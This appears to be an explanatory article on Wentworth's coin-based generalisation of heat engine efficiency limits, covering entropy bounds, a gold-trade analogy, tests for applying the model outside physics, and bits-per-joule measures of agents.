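Touchette and Lloyd's theorem still holds because it concerns entropy reduction, which measures how much the range of outcomes narrows. For any one goal, the message is fixed. With the password, the outcome is certain to be that message, and without it the outcome is almost certain to be 0. Both cases have practically no entropy, so the password makes almost no difference by Touchette and Lloyd's measure (own calculation). Wentworth's measure counts how many different outcomes the system can bring about on demand, and the password adds a vast number of them.

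The coin rules also permit such locks (own calculation). A transformation can compare fifty coins with a guess and, only if they match, swap a thousand known heads into places the user chooses. The password gives access to those heads, but they were in known places beforehand and so already counted as work, which someone else had to supply.

Wentworth then asked what the right limit might be. The lock example suggests roughly a doubling for each observed bit, since each known bit of the password doubles the chance of guessing the rest. Doubling can't be the whole rule, because in the small example one bit takes the system from zero to one.

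When a commenter suggested that thermodynamics might rule out such leverage over a whole physical system, Wentworth sketched a Landauer-style fix that would bound the mutual information between the system's policy and the entire world, including the system itself. A password could then give great power over one part of the world but not over all of it. Wentworth noted, however, that the policy is part of the world, so the mutual information between them is just the policy's entropy. This is true of any policy, good or bad, and Wentworth did not know how to derive a useful limit from it.

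### From low entropy to a chosen goal

Low entropy is an odd target, since a reliably bad outcome has as little entropy as a reliably good one. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) credits Delvenne and Sandberg with suggesting, in 2013, how to extend Touchette and Lloyd's result to more general cost functions. In 2026 a research fellow at Dovetail Research, which studies the theory of agents, proved a version of the result for systems that steer towards a goal.

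To apply this theorem, one first chooses a goal distribution, which gives the desired probability of each outcome. A policy's loss is its Kullback–Leibler divergence from that goal, a measure of mismatch that is zero when the two distributions agree. The baseline is the best policy that has only limited information, or none. If a policy meets the goal perfectly, its actions must share at least as much information with the environment as the baseline's loss. If it falls short, a correction term weakens this bound. The baseline is easier to find than ΔH_blind because a simple iterative procedure converges on it for any goal whose outcomes are all achievable, without a search over starting distributions.

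In one example, an agent needs to go out on a day with a 50% chance of rain. It can take an umbrella, leave it at home, or stay in, and it succeeds only if it goes out properly equipped for the weather. Without any information about the weather, it succeeds at most half the time, which is a loss of one bit. An agent that always succeeds must therefore have at least one bit of information about the weather. The theorem also implies that an agent that succeeds 99% of the time has some information about it.

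Touchette and Lloyd's older bound holds even if the agent that succeeds 99% of the time has no information about the weather. That agent removes only 0.92 bits of entropy (own calculation), which is less than a blind policy can remove. An agent that stays at home every day removes the full bit without observing the weather, because it is certain to fail.

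## Deciding whether the model fits a case outside physics

Wentworth's first post ends with three conditions for thermodynamic limits to appear outside physics: nobody can gain information about the system in advance, nobody loses low-level information about it, and some further constraint applies, such as a conserved quantity. The second condition can hold because physics forbids the loss or because the people involved don't want to discard information. The derivation also requires that the goal be to obtain a resource with near certainty and that the total entropy be the sum of the pools' entropies.

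| Question | How a wrong answer shows |
|---|---|
| Is some quantity conserved? | The resource appears from nowhere or vanishes, so it has no price in bits |
| Are the steps invertible? | One pool yields work on its own |
| Is the designer unable to look? | The yield exceeds the limit by an amount that depends on what someone observed |
| Is the goal to obtain a resource with certainty? | The user is satisfied without knowing where the resource is, or has plenty of it and is still not satisfied |
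| Do the pools' entropies add? | Two pools at the same temperature yield work |

The last two questions are easy to overlook, but the answers can determine whether the 37% limit matters. Suppose a user wants heads in a private store and doesn't care which coins show them. Swapping a thousand hot coins for a thousand outside tails then brings in about 200 heads, with no cold pool and no waste (own calculation). The limit matters only if the user needs to know which coins are heads.

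For the last question, take two hot pools in which each coin in one pool matches its partner in the other. The second pool adds no uncertainty to the first, so the pair holds only half the entropy that the efficiency formula assumes. The formula gives zero because the pools have the same temperature, but if the pools are large, the best rule turns almost two thirds of all their heads into work.

The user also has to list the allowed actions. A reader of *Generalized Stat Mech* could not tell whether the engine's operator may pick out particular coins in the pools or only draw them at random, and the two rules would give different engines. The user doesn't have to check for equilibrium or equal probabilities, because Lorell's proof of the second law in *Generalized Stat Mech* assumes neither. The microstates can even change from one kind of thing to another, such as from a 40-dimensional vector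 to the colour of a crayon.

Outside physics, we often can't count the configurations. Lorell describes a way to compare entropies without counting, using air in a well-insulated cylinder with a weight bouncing on the piston. If friction is low, the air keeps returning to the same pressure and temperature. The number of microstates can't fall at any point in the cycle, and it must return to its starting value, so it can't rise either. Every state along the cycle therefore has the same entropy. The same reasoning would work for any system that an experimenter can take through a cycle, provided Lorell's assumptions hold.

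### A trade in gold

Shortly before Wentworth's posts, Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety, derived the engine limit from a trade in gold. In his example, a US president wants gold, which sells for $1 a kilogram in California and $5 in New York. The president may tax or subsidize trade between states but may not seize anything. The best policy is a tax of just under $4 a kilogram, collected in gold, because nobody would sell if the tax were any higher. Of each kilogram that leaves California, the president keeps almost 0.8 kg, and the remaining 0.2 kg or so sells in New York for the dollar that the Californian sellers want.

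California is the hot body here, because a low price corresponds to a high temperature. Carnot's formula gives 1 − 1/5, or 80%, just as 1 − 2/3.17 gives 37% for the coins. Moving gold from New York to California is the counterpart of running a refrigerator. The president must offer a subsidy of just over $4 per kilogram, which is 4 kg of gold at California's price. With prices of $9 and $10, the subsidy falls to $1, or 0.11 kg. A refrigerator likewise needs less energy when the inside and outside temperatures are closer.

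Gold passes the first test, since trade neither creates nor destroys it. The president wants to own it for certain, and Shlegeris notes that the utilities of the two states can be added if both are measured in dollars. The other two tests give odder results, since the story doesn't require trade to be invertible, and the president could inspect every household in California without getting any more gold. The ban on seizure replaces both conditions. No state accepts a deal that leaves it worse off, so total utility can't fall, which corresponds to the second law. A president who could confiscate gold would need only one state, much as a designer who could merge configurations would need only one pool.

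The 80% applies to the first kilograms. As gold moves, the two prices approach each other, quickly in a small market and slowly in a large one. Shlegeris compares a large market to a body with a large heat capacity.

Wentworth's second post extends the comparison to equilibrium. Two bodies are in thermal equilibrium when their temperatures match, and in the general model any number of pools are in equilibrium when all their prices match. Likewise, each trader in a market has a problem with its own Lagrange multipliers. In equilibrium these are equal across traders, and economists call the shared values market prices.

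The comparison breaks down because utilities can't always be added. One pool can lose 2 bits of entropy if another gains 3, since a bit is the same thing in both, but utility has no such common unit. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a forum post comparing ways to measure how strongly a system steers towards an outcome, points out that the standard theorem deriving utilities from a person's choices leaves their scale arbitrary. This means those choices can't show whether one person's gain outweighs another's loss. Wentworth concludes that every thermal equilibrium is an economic equilibrium, but not the reverse. The problem doesn't affect Shlegeris's 80%, which depends only on what buyers and sellers will accept.

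### Changing the rules

Wentworth lists several ways to extend the model. With more than two pools, an engine can run between any two whose heads are worth different numbers of bits. Suppose a third pool has a heads-probability of 0.15, so a head from it is worth 2.50 bits (own calculation). With the cold pool taking the waste, a head from this pool yields 0.21 heads of work, compared with 0.37 for a head from the hot pool. An engine that draws equally on the hot and third pools has an efficiency of at most 29%, although Carnot's formula for the hottest and coldest pools still gives 37%. For physical engines with several baths, *An Information-Theoretic Bound on Thermodynamic Efficiency and the Generalized Carnot's Theorem* (2026) derives the exact maximum, which tightens Carnot's limit in the same way.

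*Generally speaking*, an article on the Quantum Frontiers blog, explains that the average work a system with several conserved quantities can yield depends on what can leak into it. If only heat can leak in, the work equals the change in one kind of free energy. If particles can too, it equals the change in another kind, the grand potential. Someone applying the coin model would likewise have to identify everything the pools can exchange before calculating a limit. Some constraints are not simple sums over the pools. Wentworth would treat these as linear for small changes, so their trade-off rates would hold only near the current state.

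A pool can also have more heads than tails. If its heads-probability is 0.8, removing a head raises its maximum entropy by 2 bits, and Wentworth observes that a designer could take heads for free until the excess ran out. The designer can go further (own calculation) by turning over every coin in a pool of a thousand, so that about 800 heads become 200, and putting the surplus of about 600 into outside coins in a fixed order. This rule is invertible and conserves heads, and it extracts three quarters of the pool's heads as work without a second pool. Shlegeris's corresponding example is a state that will pay others to take its nuclear waste. Wentworth presumes that a physical system like this would be highly unstable.

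The widest extension is to Bayesian reasoning, in which people revise probabilities as evidence arrives. Wentworth notes that this is equivalent to maximizing entropy again with the observed value held fixed, so almost any probabilistic model can take the heat engine's mathematical form. Wentworth concedes that the result need not be interesting, since the interesting behaviour comes from compression combined with other constraints. Being able to write a problem in this form is therefore no evidence that it has an efficiency limit.

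### A robot that collects cans

Suppose a robot collects a thousand empty cans scattered over a park and stacks them at a depot (own example and calculation). The number of cans is conserved, and the designer doesn't know where they are. The robot sees them, however, so its memory has to be counted as part of the system. Otherwise the robot will appear to beat the limit. The cans' entropies add only if their positions are independent. If the wind has blown the cans into drifts, adding the entropies overstates the uncertainty.

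The robot fails the invertibility test because it takes each can to the depot from wherever it finds it, which merges a huge number of starting arrangements into one. The coin rules forbid this. The atoms in the park still obey reversible laws, so the missing information must leave as heat, and Landauer's principle gives the minimum amount of heat. If a can could be in any of a million places, its position holds about 20 bits, and removing that uncertainty releases at least 6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. Lifting a 15-gram can by one metre takes about 0.15 joules, more than two billion billion times as much.

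A limit therefore exists, but it would never affect the design. The coin model is informative only when getting rid of uncertainty uses up something scarce, and a robot that can warm the surrounding air can get rid of an almost unlimited amount of uncertainty.

### The two barriers Wentworth names

In the second post, Wentworth names two barriers to using the model outside physics. The first is that transformations there need not be invertible. His remedy, which comes from the comments on the first post, is to separate the steps that reduce the possibilities from those that only move uncertainty around. Only the second kind of step would behave like thermodynamics.

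The split is easy to calculate for the coins (own calculation). Sorting two hot coins merges head-tail with tail-head. One or the other comes up 32% of the time, and the sort then discards one bit, so it discards 0.32 bits on average. Each discarded bit lets the user extract another 0.5 heads of work from the hot pool, so the sort adds an average of 0.16 heads. A user who could count the discarded bits in another problem could add the work they allow to the ordinary limit, but Wentworth gives no general method for counting them.

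A commenter on the second post offered a "wild speculation" about neural networks, where reversible steps are already separate from steps that lose information. Each layer's weights can be written as a rotation, a stretch along fixed axes, and another rotation. The rotations are invertible. Information is lost where a stretch factor is zero and where the layer replaces negative values with zero. The commenter suggested that a network trained to tell dogs from cats uses its rotations to move relevant information to where it will survive. To test this, one could keep the stretches, randomize the rotations, then search for the best rotations and check whether they resemble the originals. A match would show that the stretches largely determine the rotations, which is weaker than showing that the network obeys an efficiency limit.

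The second barrier is that extracting a resource is only a subgoal in most problems. Someone who wants cans recycled, for example, still has to recycle them after stacking them. Wentworth suggests looking for such subgoals in each problem, but would prefer a general method for connecting any goal to the engine. Wentworth expects both barriers to take some legwork and thinks they are probably tractable.

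A later result of Wentworth's, that maximizing utility is equivalent to minimizing description length, looks like a candidate for that method, because the heat engine is also a compression problem. As *Towards Measures of Optimisation* explains it, one starts with a utility u(x) for each of a finite number of outcomes and turns the utilities into probabilities:

P(x) = 2^u(x) / Z,

where Z is the sum of 2^u over all outcomes. The best code for these probabilities uses log₂ Z − u(x) bits to record outcome x. An action that raises expected utility by one unit therefore shortens the average record by one bit. With utilities of 2, 1 and 0, the three records take 0.81, 1.81 and 2.81 bits (own calculation). This at least separates reliable success from reliable failure, which both have zero entropy.

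The result doesn't provide an exchange rate between goals and resources. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* observes that the change from utility to bits amounts to adding a constant, so the number of bits depends on the scale chosen for utility. If every utility is multiplied by ten, the best outcome exceeds the worst by 20 bits instead of 2, although the person's preferences are the same. A head added to the hot pool is worth 2 bits whatever the utility scale, because those bits come from counting configurations. Nothing in the result connects the two kinds of bit, so the second barrier remains.

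An older measure by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky avoids the problem of scale by using only the order of preference among outcomes. It takes the probability of getting an outcome at least this good by default and converts it to bits, so the second best of eight equally likely outcomes scores 2 bits. But someone has to choose the default. One commenter noted that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and argued that finding the right default is basically the entire problem.

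### What became of the model

When a reader asked whether the first post was the best thing Wentworth had written, Wentworth called it "certainly the most technically beautiful thing". This prompted another reader to look for strategic lessons in the post, such as "You can only steer what you can predict". That reader later traced the lessons partly to an unrelated idea from two weeks before.

Others have treated the posts as a starting point for further work. *Cognitive Work and AI Safety* draws an analogy between thermodynamics and AI safety. A commenter agreed that the analogy risked "dangerous superficiality" and recommended reading the heat engine posts carefully to deepen it. *[Public Draft v0.0] AGI* extends Carnot's limit to "any kind of engine" and divides an optimizer into a modeler, an engine and an actuator, but its author notes that the argument still needs to be developed.

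Lorell wrote in 2024 that attempts to apply statistical mechanics beyond physics "tend to be pretty shallow and unsatisfying". *Generalized Stat Mech* was meant to start a series that would do better, though Lorell doubted that the rest would appear. Wentworth later told the writer of another series on the subject that he and Lorell had written only that one post and had no more in development.

One reader of *Generalized Stat Mech* objected that Boltzmann's derivation of the second law "proves too much", since the same argument run backwards would make entropy increase towards the past. Lorell's version seems to avoid this problem because it assumes that the present macrostate determines the next one. Running the argument backwards would require the present macrostate to determine the previous one, but many different pasts can lead to the same tank of lukewarm water.

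### Measuring agents in bits per joule

Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, connect agents to thermodynamics without replacing energy with another quantity. They propose two measures, both in bits per joule. One divides the new information an agent stores about the structure of its environment by the energy it uses. The other divides the agent's control, meaning the information its actions can carry into its later observations, by the energy those actions take. An agent that can reliably bring about any of eight distinguishable results has 3 bits of control.

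By Landauer's principle, an agent that reuses its memory at room temperature can learn at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits for each joule it gives off as heat. At that rate, the 20 watts that a human brain uses would allow 7 × 10²¹ bits a second (own calculation). Takahashi and Hayashi say today's AI training is many orders of magnitude from the limit, and they attribute its diminishing returns to algorithms and engineering losses. In their example of tidying a room, as with the can-collecting robot, real motors give off far more heat than the theoretical minimum.

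Whether there is an upper limit on bits per joule depends on which steps are counted. Takahashi and Hayashi describe copying the environment's state into a blank memory supplied from outside. This copying can release as little heat as desired, so the bits per joule have no upper limit. Including the work of preparing the blank memory restores the limit.

This proposal concerns real energy and heat, so its users don't have to find a stand-in for energy or ask whether the underlying steps are invertible. They still face Wentworth's second barrier. Takahashi and Hayashi stress that their learning measure counts information, not reward, and their control measure counts the results an agent could bring about, whether or not anyone wants them.
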